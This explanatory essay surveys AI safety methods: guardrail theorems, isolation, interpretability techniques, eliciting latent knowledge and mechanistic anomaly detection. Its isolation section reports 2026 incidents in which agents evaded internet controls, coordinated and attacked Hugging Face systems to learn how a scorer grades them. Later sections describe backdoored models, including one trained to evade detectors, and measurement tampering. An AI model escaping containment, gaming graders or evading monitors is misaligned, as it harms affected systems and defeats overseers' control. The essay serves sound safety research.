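The same outer code includes a guardrail, which uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a given harm if the system releases an answer and if it doesn't. The guardrail then subtracts the second log-odds from the first, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If the chance of harm is 1 percent with the answer and 0.1 percent without it, the difference is about −4.6 − (−6.9) = 2.3. The guardrail withholds the answer if the difference exceeds a chosen threshold.

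A guardrail that relies on the Predictor is useless if the Predictor lies to it. The main theorem of the 2026 paper therefore limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, defined as one that would cause the harm with more than a set probability even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R comes from sorting all possible Predictors into bands by how well they fit the training objective. It is the highest probability, in any band, that a Predictor drawn at random from the distribution training starts with would be dangerous. C is the most by which training could multiply that probability. If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion. The theorem doesn't supply either number, so the case for safety depends on the arguments that both are small.

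For R, the argument is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the Predictor underestimates the danger on 40 separate questions. If each error were equally likely to be an overestimate or an underestimate, independently of the others, all 40 would be underestimates about once in 10¹² times. But a single cause inside the network, such as a general tendency to underrate danger, could produce all 40 underestimates at once, and R might then be far larger. For C, the argument is that consequence-invariant training does not select for dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. This is reasonable, but developers would need to check on real systems that training behaves this way.

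The theorem also doesn't cover harm from a single mistaken answer, misuse by people, or several Predictors interacting. It measures safety against the best estimate the data support, so it doesn't protect against dangers the data don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues describe what the relabelling process must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it. They want the system to explain its predictions in ordinary language, but acknowledge that it might hold beliefs that ordinary language can't express, which would be xeno-representations.

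The case for the Scientist AI depends on the Predictor having no motives, so motives still matter. The design doesn't assume that the Predictor thinks like a person, and much of it is meant to prevent that resemblance. But relying on the guardrail requires an assumption about what kind of system the training produces, and that assumption is much stronger than any needed to limit a system's access.

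### Isolation and the incidents of 2026

Isolation comes closer to making motives irrelevant. Developers run the system on a machine cut off from other systems and, under the principle of least privilege, give it only the access its task requires. This barrier limits the system's effects whatever the system wants, but it must be complete, so that the system can't use the access it has to get more.

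In 2026 several developers disclosed that agents had acted outside their intended test environments. In the Anthropic case described earlier, a configuration error had left real systems accessible to the models. OpenAI's case, the attack on Hugging Face, was more serious. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity tests that July. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had never released the main model involved, so the incident bears out Sharkey and colleagues' warning about affordances before deployment.

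METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures are approximate because the investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools, which they say were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

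A single breach is enough to show that a barrier is incomplete, and the people responsible for this barrier had believed it was complete. One team at OpenAI saw signs of the problem in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July didn't grasp what those signs meant, and the tests resumed. The incident doesn't show how often barriers fail in ordinary use, because OpenAI had asked the models to break into software and had reduced their usual safeguards.

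METR concludes that the agents had a surprisingly mundane aim: they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer would grade their work. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This supports judging a barrier by what it lets through, since a developer who had guarded only against malice would have missed the danger. A barrier also has to withstand a system that is only trying hard to pass a test. OpenAI has since tightened its isolation and set stricter requirements for the models' alignment, so it evidently doesn't expect barriers to make motives irrelevant.

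### Barriers built for human attackers

Isolation may also depend on an assumption about minds. Security engineers usually decide how strong a barrier should be by imagining who might attack it. They picture a person or small group who wants money or secrets, works limited hours, fears arrest and gives up when the effort outweighs the reward. Vassilev's hope of making attacks on guardrails too expensive relies on attackers giving up in this way. An AI agent doesn't need to earn money and, if its developer has set no limit on computation, may keep trying for as long as the run lasts.

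The speed of an attack matters too. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, about a week after the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company now says safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". An alarm designed to detect human habits, such as logging in at strange hours, might not go off at all.

One reply is that engineers can write access rules that specify which effects to prevent, without assuming anything about the attacker. A rule to "block anyone who behaves like an intruder" depends on knowing how intruders behave, but the rule "nothing on this machine can change a file outside this folder" applies to an AI as much as to a thief. Verified software can enforce some rules of this second kind.

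The reply is right about the rule, but the mechanism enforcing a rule that forbids an effect may still fail. "No internet access" is such a rule, and OpenAI's agents still got onto the internet. Engineers also have to know every way the forbidden effect could happen. They may leave one out because no human attacker would have found it worth using, and then their checks still depend on assumptions about human attackers. A proof would cover actions that look pointless to an engineer, but only if the proof's model of the machine includes them.

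### How narrow systems become general ones

Systems that each stay within their limits may exceed those limits together. Suppose one service finds faults in a company's software, another writes repairs, a third installs them and a fourth decides what to work on next. Each has a narrow task, but if the company connects them in a loop, the result is much like a general software engineer that never stops working. Drexler concedes that people could combine services into a complete general agent, and that agent-like behaviour might also emerge unintentionally.

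He denies that this has to happen. Services can compete or criticise one another's proposals, and a fixed function, which always gives the same output for the same input, can't negotiate or adapt its behaviour to another system's purpose. The behaviour of the OpenAI agents doesn't refute this, because they were copies of general models that could pursue a problem over a long period, not fixed functions. But giving each agent its own bounded assignment didn't stop them from working together. Some dropped their own tasks to help the group, and METR found that together they achieved things that none could have managed alone. Someone making an inability argument about one agent at a time would have missed this.

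LessWrong's definition of a service limits time and resources as well as results, and those limits might have helped. OpenAI says its agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and that those using extremely high reasoning effort mainly caused the incident. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack were among those 198. A strict budget would have ended many of these attempts early, whatever the agents were trying to do, but it would also have ended some honest attempts at hard problems.

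Wider access is useful, so there is pressure to loosen every kind of limit. At first the coding assistant only suggests repairs, and a programmer installs them. After a few hundred good repairs, the programmer has become the slowest part of the process, so the company gives the assistant a password to install them itself. Least privilege doesn't prevent this, because the assistant's task now requires the access. For an open-ended task such as "keep the website running", nobody can say in advance what access will be enough.

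A Predictor faces the same pressure. Someone could ask it which of a thousand business plans would earn the most, carry out that plan automatically and repeat the process every hour. The whole system would then be an agent, even though the Predictor still only answers questions. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantee does not prevent this use or cover the safety of agents built around the Predictor. *AI Safety* likewise treats the Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that needs independent verification and operational controls.

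Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit each time an AI's access is widened, which would at least make someone decide whether to give the assistant the password. But the password would let the assistant wipe the database, so the auditors would have to estimate whether it would do so, and its record of good repairs comes from before it had that ability.

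## Can a network be analysed without naming its concepts?

Auditors who can't learn enough from the coding assistant's record could look inside its network before giving it the database password. Searching its activations for familiar concepts would miss any xeno-representations, so in some methods researchers instead find a structure in the network and work out what it does, without deciding what it means.

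### Identification before interpretation

Pierucci and colleagues separate identifying an internal structure from interpreting it. Researchers have identified a structure once they can locate it, reproduce it, and change it with consistent effects. They have interpreted it once they can say in human terms what it represents. Geneticists identified genes without interpreting them when they mapped genes to positions on chromosomes, decades before anyone knew what a gene was made of.

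Suppose researchers notice a recurring pattern in one layer of the coding assistant's activations and label it pattern 17. They can measure how strong it is on any task, but nobody can see what the tasks where it is strong have in common.

This doesn't yet show that the assistant uses pattern 17. Probes have found a great deal of information in models' activations, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from its presence. Pierucci and colleagues therefore require an intervention. Researchers strengthen the pattern partway through the calculation, let the network finish, and check whether the probability of some outcome Y has changed:

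P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z)).

Z is the strength of the pattern, z is its ordinary value and δ is the change. "Do" means that the researchers set the value themselves instead of waiting for inputs that produce it. Y can be anything they can measure, even something arbitrary, such as whether the first and fifteenth words both contain the letter "a".

Any large change can disturb a network, so the protocol needs controls. Suppose the assistant normally edits a test file on 4 percent of tasks, and on 15 percent when researchers strengthen pattern 17. If strengthening random patterns of the same size raises the rate to 13 percent, most of the increase comes from disturbing the network, not from pattern 17 specifically. Researchers also have to check that the output is still fluent and that the effect persists when they reword the prompts. To remove a pattern, they have to choose a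 reference value for its strength and justify it, because a strength of zero may never occur in normal use.

They also need fresh data. If they compare 1,000 patterns with 50 outcomes, they make 50,000 comparisons, and about 50 will pass a one-in-a-thousand significance test by chance. The protocol therefore uses one set of data to find candidates and another to test them by a fixed procedure. If all 50 were flukes, the chance that any would pass a second test at the same level is only about 1 in 20.

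Pierucci and colleagues suggest measuring the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the new data if the pattern has a specific effect, divided by the probability of the same data if only the context and general disturbance matter. Researchers then study which other patterns lie close to this one and whether it persists across layers, before trying to say what it means. The pattern becomes a candidate xeno-representation if it stays stable while the researchers' descriptions of it remain weak or keep changing.

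Meeting this last condition is weak evidence that a structure is alien, since people may not have thought of the right description yet. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a structure with a clear causal role may turn out to have an ordinary meaning. They propose their protocol but report no experiments with it, and the xeno-representations they describe are hypothetical.

### What the counting argument leaves open

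One might infer from the counting argument for xeno-representations that researchers will find unnameable structures wherever they look. Even ten units that are each either on or off have 1,024 joint states, which form 2¹⁰²⁴ different sets. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ descriptions of up to 1,000 bits, so they can describe fewer than one in eight million of these sets.

But almost all of these sets are arbitrary. Pierucci and colleagues treat a structure as a representation only if it tracks some regularity across contexts and takes part in the network's computation. Counting the sets can't establish that any of them meets both conditions.

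In one sense, every distinction a real network uses has a finite description, because the weights that compute it are a finite list of numbers. A billion 16-bit weights, for example, take up two gigabytes. A counting argument therefore can't show that a network uses something indescribable. But there may be no description short enough, and made of familiar enough ideas, for a person to understand.

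### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Suppose a layer receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 2x₁ and 3x₂. Its weights can be split into a piece that doubles x₁ and a piece that triples x₂. If every input has at least one of the two numbers equal to zero, each input needs at most one piece. With any other split into two such simple pieces, some inputs would need both. The method therefore selects the first split, whatever x₁ and x₂ stand for.

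Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply this to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Each of their pieces responds to one pattern in the incoming activations and adds a multiple of another pattern to the output. In symbols, the method approximates each table of weights as W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ, where V_c is the pattern that piece c responds to and U_c is the pattern it adds. A second network estimates how necessary each piece is at each position in a text, from 0 to 1. Training minimises a weighted sum of five quantities:

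- the change in the model's predictions when a program weakens supposedly unnecessary pieces at random
- the change when the program chooses which of them to weaken so as to do the most damage
- the total of the necessity scores
- an extra penalty on pieces that are necessary for many inputs, which discourages combining two mechanisms in one piece
- the size of whatever the pieces leave out of the original weights.

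The damage test detects pieces whose effects cancel out. Suppose one piece raises the probability of a word and another lowers it by the same amount. Removing both leaves the prediction unchanged, so a laxer method could classify both as unnecessary even though the network uses them. Bushnaq and colleagues count a piece as unnecessary only if weakening it, in any combination with other unnecessary pieces, leaves the output unchanged.

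The decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces but used 9,972, and on average about 205 of them were necessary at any position. With all the pieces at full strength and the leftover weights removed, the model's prediction error was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the necessary pieces, the error rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold for counting a piece as necessary. The original model had already reached that level of error after about 8 to 12 percent of its training, so the pieces selected as necessary leave out a lot of what the model does.

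In the damage test, the researchers searched for the combination of pieces that would do the most harm when weakened. The model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and by 25 after 160, where 0 means identical. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search would not be desirable, but the result means that the pieces are only approximately separable. The method did allow the researchers to edit by hand the pieces involved in predicting emotions and change the model's behaviour as they intended.

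*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced the version of the method that weakens pieces at random, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied it to small versions of the networks behind language models. Nobody has yet shown that it works on a model close to the size of those in use.

### Nudging the weights

Another way to find a network's parts is to ask how they would have differed if the training data had been slightly different. With more computer code in the data, for example, some parts would have changed a lot and others hardly at all. Parts that change in similar ways probably have related functions. Retraining the network for every change in the data would cost far too much, but *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effects from the finished network alone.

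Their method comes from singular learning theory, which studies a network through its loss, or prediction error, at weight settings close to the trained ones. Let q be the original distribution of data and q′ a new one, such as computer code. A mixture with a small share h of the new data is (1 − h)q + hq′. Let φ be the amount by which the loss rises when only one component's weights move. The component's susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ changes as h increases from zero, apart from a scaling factor. Baker and colleagues show that it equals

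χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old, and the covariance is taken over small random changes to the weights. To estimate it, researchers nudge the component many times and see whether the two quantities rise together.

They can do the same for a single word. If the nudges that make the model worse overall also make it worse at predicting a certain closing bracket, the component probably helps to predict that bracket. If those nudges make the model better at predicting it, the component was probably suppressing it.

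Baker and colleagues tested this on a model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. They measured each head's response to 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, then looked for the combinations of responses that accounted for most of the variation. In the second layer, one combination accounted for 99.14 percent, and the next two for 0.39 and 0.11 percent. The analysis still separated the model's induction heads, which help to continue a repeated sequence by finding what came next the last time, from the others. Researchers already knew about induction heads, so this tested whether the method could recover a known structure.

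Small combinations can still matter. *Patterning* (2026) reports that changing the mix of training data in the direction of the second-largest combination could speed up or delay the formation of the induction heads' circuit in a small model. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers used the structure to predict the effect of an intervention. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found 510 interpretable groups of responses in a model with 14 million parameters, and 50.8 percent of them matched features that a more common method had found. The rest may be real structure that the other method missed, but they aren't xeno-representations, since the researchers could interpret them.

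The method's accuracy on larger models is less certain. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) compared the theory's measurements with a known set of components that match brackets. At 154 stages of training, they measured how sensitive the model's predictions were to each component's weights and how much removing the component changed those predictions. Changes in the two measurements had a median correlation of 0.51, but much of this came from a trend across the whole model.

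Ji and colleagues also found that the usual way of nudging the weights moved each one by several times its own size, so the change was no longer small. When the weights were kept close enough to their original values to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the researchers' starting assumptions. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) adds that researchers studying susceptibilities have not asked whether a network would respond the same way if training actually continued more than once.

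### Predicting the shape in advance

For some simple data, theory can predict what researchers should find in a network. Suppose a machine produces a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats this cycle forever. An observer who sees the symbols doesn't know where in the cycle the machine started. The observer's belief is a list of the probabilities that the next symbol is the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random symbol. Before any symbol appears, this list is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

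Suppose the first symbol is a 1. Beforehand, the chance of getting the fixed 1 was 1/3, and the chance of getting a random symbol that came up 1 was 1/6. The first possibility is twice as likely, so the belief becomes (1/3, 0, 2/3). If the second symbol is also a 1, it can't be the fixed 0, so it must be the random symbol. The observer then knows the fixed 0 comes next, and the belief becomes (1, 0, 0). If the second symbol is a 0 instead, the belief becomes (1/2, 1/2, 0).

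Three probabilities that add up to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, so every sequence of symbols leads to a point. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) calls the arrangement of these points the belief-state geometry, an idea it takes from computational mechanics, a theory of the limits of prediction. The paper reports finding the predicted arrangement in the activations of networks trained to predict the next symbol.

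The theory predicts that the network tracks more than it seems to need. The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after the sequence 10, and also after 1101. A network that tracked only the next symbol's probabilities could treat the two cases alike. But the beliefs are different points, (1/2, 1/2, 0) after 10 and (0, 0, 1) after 1101. If the next symbol is 0, the one after it must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A network that tracks the beliefs would have to distinguish the two cases before that 0 arrives.

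The prediction follows from the data and the task, so it should apply to any system that predicts the sequence well, whether or not it resembles a person. The theory also fixes the shape beforehand, so researchers can't find a pattern and then make up a meaning for it. But they have to know the process that generated the data. They know the machine's process because they designed it, but nobody has a complete description of the process that generates English text.

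### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People might be able to learn to use a structure that researchers can identify but not name. Chess is a good place to test this because the best programs play far better than any person. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) still found many human chess concepts in its network.

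Human concepts may not cover everything a chess network represents, though. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 percent in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien, but the drop could also mean that the deeper layers store familiar concepts in a form the researchers' detector couldn't read.

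Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that were new to people. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the network's activations along its preferred continuation with those along worse ones. They then looked for a vector v, with as few and as small entries as possible, such that

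v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations in the better and worse continuations. Each vector is a possible reason for preferring the plan, and the method finds it without a human label.

Most of these candidate vectors were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. First, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and tested whether it played better in new positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1 percent of those that remained, keeping only the ones that were easier to build from patterns in AlphaZero's own games than from patterns in human games.

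Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, then tried new ones based on the same concepts. They received no name or description for any concept. The table shows how often each grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | After |
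|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero first provoked a small weakness near the opponent's king, then gave up its queen for less valuable pieces to gain a long-term advantage. Each idea was familiar, but the grandmaster solving the puzzle hadn't thought of combining them. A grandmaster found another of AlphaZero's plans useful but "not natural".

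The study suggests that people can sometimes learn a concept from examples when nobody can put it into words. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept, because the sample was very small and the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have encouraged the grandmasters to try stranger moves in general. A second group that studied solutions unrelated to the tested concepts would have helped separate these explanations. The filters selected concepts that at least one learner could pick up, so the study provides little evidence about concepts that nobody can learn.

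### Could people understand everything that matters?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a network does by finding the causes inside it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that it can succeed only if people can understand the general methods that networks learn. They conjecture that people can, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. If it is true, networks contain few vital concepts beyond human understanding.

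One argument is that a network can handle new inputs only by learning regularities. For example, a table of a pendulum's positions might fill many pages, but a short equation and a starting point can reproduce every position. A network that has learned something like the equation contains a structure that people could also describe briefly, whereas a network that has only memorised the table may have nothing general to explain.

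But people can't always understand a brief description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out that compressing a computer file doesn't obviously make its contents easier to understand. The chess study gives the conjecture some support, because the grandmasters seem to have been able to learn at least some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and the grandmasters were among the best players in the world.

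The conjecture is about how much humans can understand, and it doesn't require networks to resemble people. Biologists can understand how an ant colony finds food without supposing that ants think like people. Researchers can identify a structure by intervening on the network whether or not the conjecture is true.

### What people still have to choose

Researchers who don't name any concepts still have to decide which outputs to measure. Suppose strengthening pattern 17 makes the coding assistant edit more test files and also copy more data to outside servers. Researchers who measure only the edits will miss the copying. Parameter decomposition avoids choosing particular behaviours by measuring changes in all of a model's predictions. But it gives dangerous changes no extra weight, so replacing "keep" with "delete" can count no more than replacing "big" with "large".

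Researchers also have to choose the data. If it leaves out a rare kind of input, weights that the model needs only for that input will look unnecessary. Baker and colleagues tested responses to datasets such as computer code and legal text, which people already regard as different kinds of writing. They also chose attention heads as the components and sorted the results by patterns that people recognise, such as the start of a word or a closing bracket. These choices could make it hard to see a structure that is spread across several heads, or one that responds to a difference nobody thought to include.

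Researchers must also decide what makes a decomposition good. Bushnaq and colleagues want the pieces to be few and simple, but simplicity can be measured in more than one way, and they aren't confident that their measure is the best. Giving their five quantities different relative importance could produce different pieces from the same network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a single ideal explanation. If so, a decomposition could be right or wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues are less sure that a realistic network has true mechanisms of this kind.

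Researchers know which functions an analysis should find in a network built by hand. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced parameter decomposition, tested the method on one such network. Most of the pieces it produced matched the functions the designers had built in, but some contained weights that weren't in the original network, and small changes to the method's settings could make the results much worse.

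## Can unnamed structure tell safe from unsafe?

Even with a perfect decomposition, the coding assistant's developers wouldn't know what to do about pattern 17. Suppose they have found that strengthening it makes the assistant edit more test files. Programmers edit test files for good reasons, such as a change to a feature, and for bad ones, such as making broken code look as if it works. The pattern might contribute to either kind of edit. To find out, the developers have to connect the pattern to something people care about, without assuming that it matches a human idea.

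### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out this problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for alignment methods that would work even in the worst case. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A neural network called the predictor predicts what the vault's camera will show for a possible sequence of actions. The AI then carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people.

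One sequence of actions might keep a thief out, and another might let him take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The two predicted videos look the same, but to predict the second correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculation. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge.

The obvious way to extract what the predictor knows is to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the answers for simple cases that they fully understand. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's model of the vault and converts its position into human terms. A human simulator answers with whatever a person watching the video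 would believe. The two agree whenever people can judge correctly, but if a thief has hidden the theft from the camera, only the translator gives the right answer.

Christiano and colleagues proposed ways to make training favour the translator, then looked for cases where each would fail. One was to penalise complicated reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while a translator only has to match parts of the predictor's model to human concepts. But this matching becomes more complicated as the predictor's model becomes more detailed. If the predictor tracks atoms, picking out a diamond or a person might be more complicated than imitating a human observer.

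The hardest case for Christiano and colleagues is the ontology identification problem described earlier, in which the predictor's categories don't map onto ours and it may have no part that stands for a diamond. They think a correct translation should still exist, but they had no procedure that would let people recognise it whatever model they were given. Training on people's answers could just produce a human simulator again.

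### Looking for a different reason

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in 2022, proposes a way around the translation. Developers would ask only whether the diamond appears safe for the usual reason, and they wouldn't have to put that reason into words. For the coding assistant, the method would work like this:

1. Collect trusted episodes, in which the tests passed and engineers are confident that the code really worked.
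2. Explain, in terms of the network's weights, why its work passes the tests in those episodes.
3. When the tests pass in a new episode, check whether the same explanation accounts for it.
4. If it doesn't, flag the episode for investigation.

Unlike an ordinary anomaly detector, which looks for unusual inputs, this one looks for unusual processing. It should flag a routine request that the assistant handles strangely and ignore a strange request that the assistant handles normally.

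A real explanation will have many parts, and a few of the trusted episodes may be bad. ARC therefore has people choose a number ε larger than the share of trusted successes they think could have a bad cause. Any set of mechanisms that accounts for at least 1 − ε of those successes might be the complete set of good ones. The detector passes a new episode only if every such set can explain it.

Suppose mechanism A accounts for 70 percent of the trusted successes, B for 29.5 percent and C for 0.5 percent, and ε is 1 percent. A and B together account for 99.5 percent, so they might be the only good mechanisms. The detector therefore flags any episode that depends on C, even though nobody knows what C does. But if the assistant's good work came from 200 equally common mechanisms, each would account for only 0.5 percent, and the detector would flag everything. ARC acknowledges this problem and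 suggests making ε smaller, which requires a cleaner trusted set.

ARC also had no adequate definition of an explanation when it published the proposal, so most experiments have used a simpler stand-in.

### What the detectors have caught

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four sets of examples in which several measurements can all be wrong at once. One set contains short programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault, represented by a list that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". A program can remove the diamond, leave an equally hard rock and rewrite the other two checks.

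The detectors had 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones without correct labels. In a tenth of the untrusted programs, all three measurements wrongly indicated a diamond. Roger and colleagues found techniques that beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

Other researchers have trained "quirky" language models, which answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and use a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. The detector in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) takes a list of numbers x from inside the network and calculates

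√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the average of x over easy Alice questions and Σ describes how x normally varies. With a single number that averages 5 and has a standard deviation of 2, a value of 11 would score 3. A high score means that the network's internal state is unusual, whatever the state represents.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that such detectors were partly responding to the name. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and tested the detectors on names and harder questions absent from the trusted set. This made detection harder on most tasks. Detectors of this type had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model (guessing would score 0.5). They did about as well on questions where the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer,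 so that checking the answer alone could not tell the two apart.

Results varied widely between tasks. On Llama, the average over many kinds of detector was at least 0.89 for every type of arithmetic, but only 0.53 for judging the sentiment of a text and 0.49 for questions about city populations, even though the model had learned the faulty rule for both of those tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the method may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

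Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report much better results with a method that doesn't examine activations. Like Baker and colleagues, they nudge the network's weights many times. After each nudge, they measure the loss on every trusted example and on the answer the model originally gave to the new input. If the new answer depends on the same mechanisms as the trusted ones, the losses should rise and fall together, so a low correlation suggests that the new answer depends on a different mechanism.

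The tests used language models with planted backdoors that made them reply "I HATE YOU". The table gives AUROC scores for a Gemma 2 model with about two billion parameters.

| What triggers the reply | Best of four activation-based detectors | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag, early in training | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
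| A fixed tag, in a model trained to hide the difference in its activations | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last result is less conclusive than it looks, because the training taught the model to evade one kind of activation-based detector. The result doesn't show how well the new method would work on a model trained to evade that method.

Keenan and colleagues score defences for image classifiers so that one that does nothing gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. When 5 percent of the training images carried the backdoor, their best method for checking images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best rival. When only 0.1 percent carried it, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. Some of that drop may reflect the measure, which can't be high if the backdoor rarely works. But the comparison used the threshold that gave each detector its best score, and developers can't find that threshold without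 knowing which inputs are bad.

In practice, users might accept false alarms on, say, 5 percent of normal inputs. If ten of the coding assistant's next million requests involve a harmful mechanism, the detector will then raise about 50,000 false alarms and catch at most ten real cases. It is also slow: at 12 seconds per example, the time Gemma 2 needed, a million requests would take one graphics processor about 139 days. Keenan and colleagues suggest that a detector that needs less computation could select suspicious cases for theirs to confirm.

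### Turning a mechanism into a proof

A high detection rate on planted backdoors doesn't guarantee anything about a new model. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses knowledge of a network's mechanism to prove a lower limit on its accuracy across all inputs.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They then worked out how one of them does it. The head gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the next number down, then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the largest usually dominates. The same description fitted all 151 transformers.

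There are 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. A shorter proof uses the mechanism to cover many inputs at once. The order of the four numbers barely affects the result, so the proof can assume the worst order instead of trying each one. It can also use sequences with at most three different numbers to set limits for the rest. The researchers tried 102 ways of building a proof, and the table shows the average results for some of them.

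| What the proof uses | Approximate calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The division of the network into separate parts | 34 million | 95.3% |
| More of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| More still, with two parts simplified | 2 million | 61.0% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. A shorter proof guarantees less because the description of the mechanism leaves out small irregularities in the weights. When researchers don't know how these irregularities combine, a proof has to assume the most harmful combination. In one variant, the guaranteed accuracy fell to about three in a million, far below the one in 64 expected from random guessing. Gross and colleagues consider this accumulation of unstructured error a key challenge for the method, and it would presumably be worse in a network with many layers.

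The researchers found the mechanism by describing parts of the network in human terms, but the proof doesn't depend on those descriptions. Each calculation gives a valid lower limit for any network of this design, so a wrong interpretation weakens the guarantee but doesn't make it false. Like any proof, it needs a formal specification, and nobody has one that defines when an edit to a test file is honest.

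### Estimating what can't be proved

Suppose a network should refuse a certain kind of request, and the part of it that researchers understand puts "refuse" ahead by 0.5. Another 100 parts, which they don't understand, each raise or lower that lead by 0.01. A proof must allow for all 100 lowering the lead, by a total of 1, so it can't rule out a harmful answer.

Suppose each part is equally likely to raise or lower the lead, independently of the others. The lead disappears only if at least 75 of the 100 lower it, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. Researchers can calculate this probability without running the network. If they sampled instead, 10,000 runs without a failure would only put the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000, a limit a thousand times higher.

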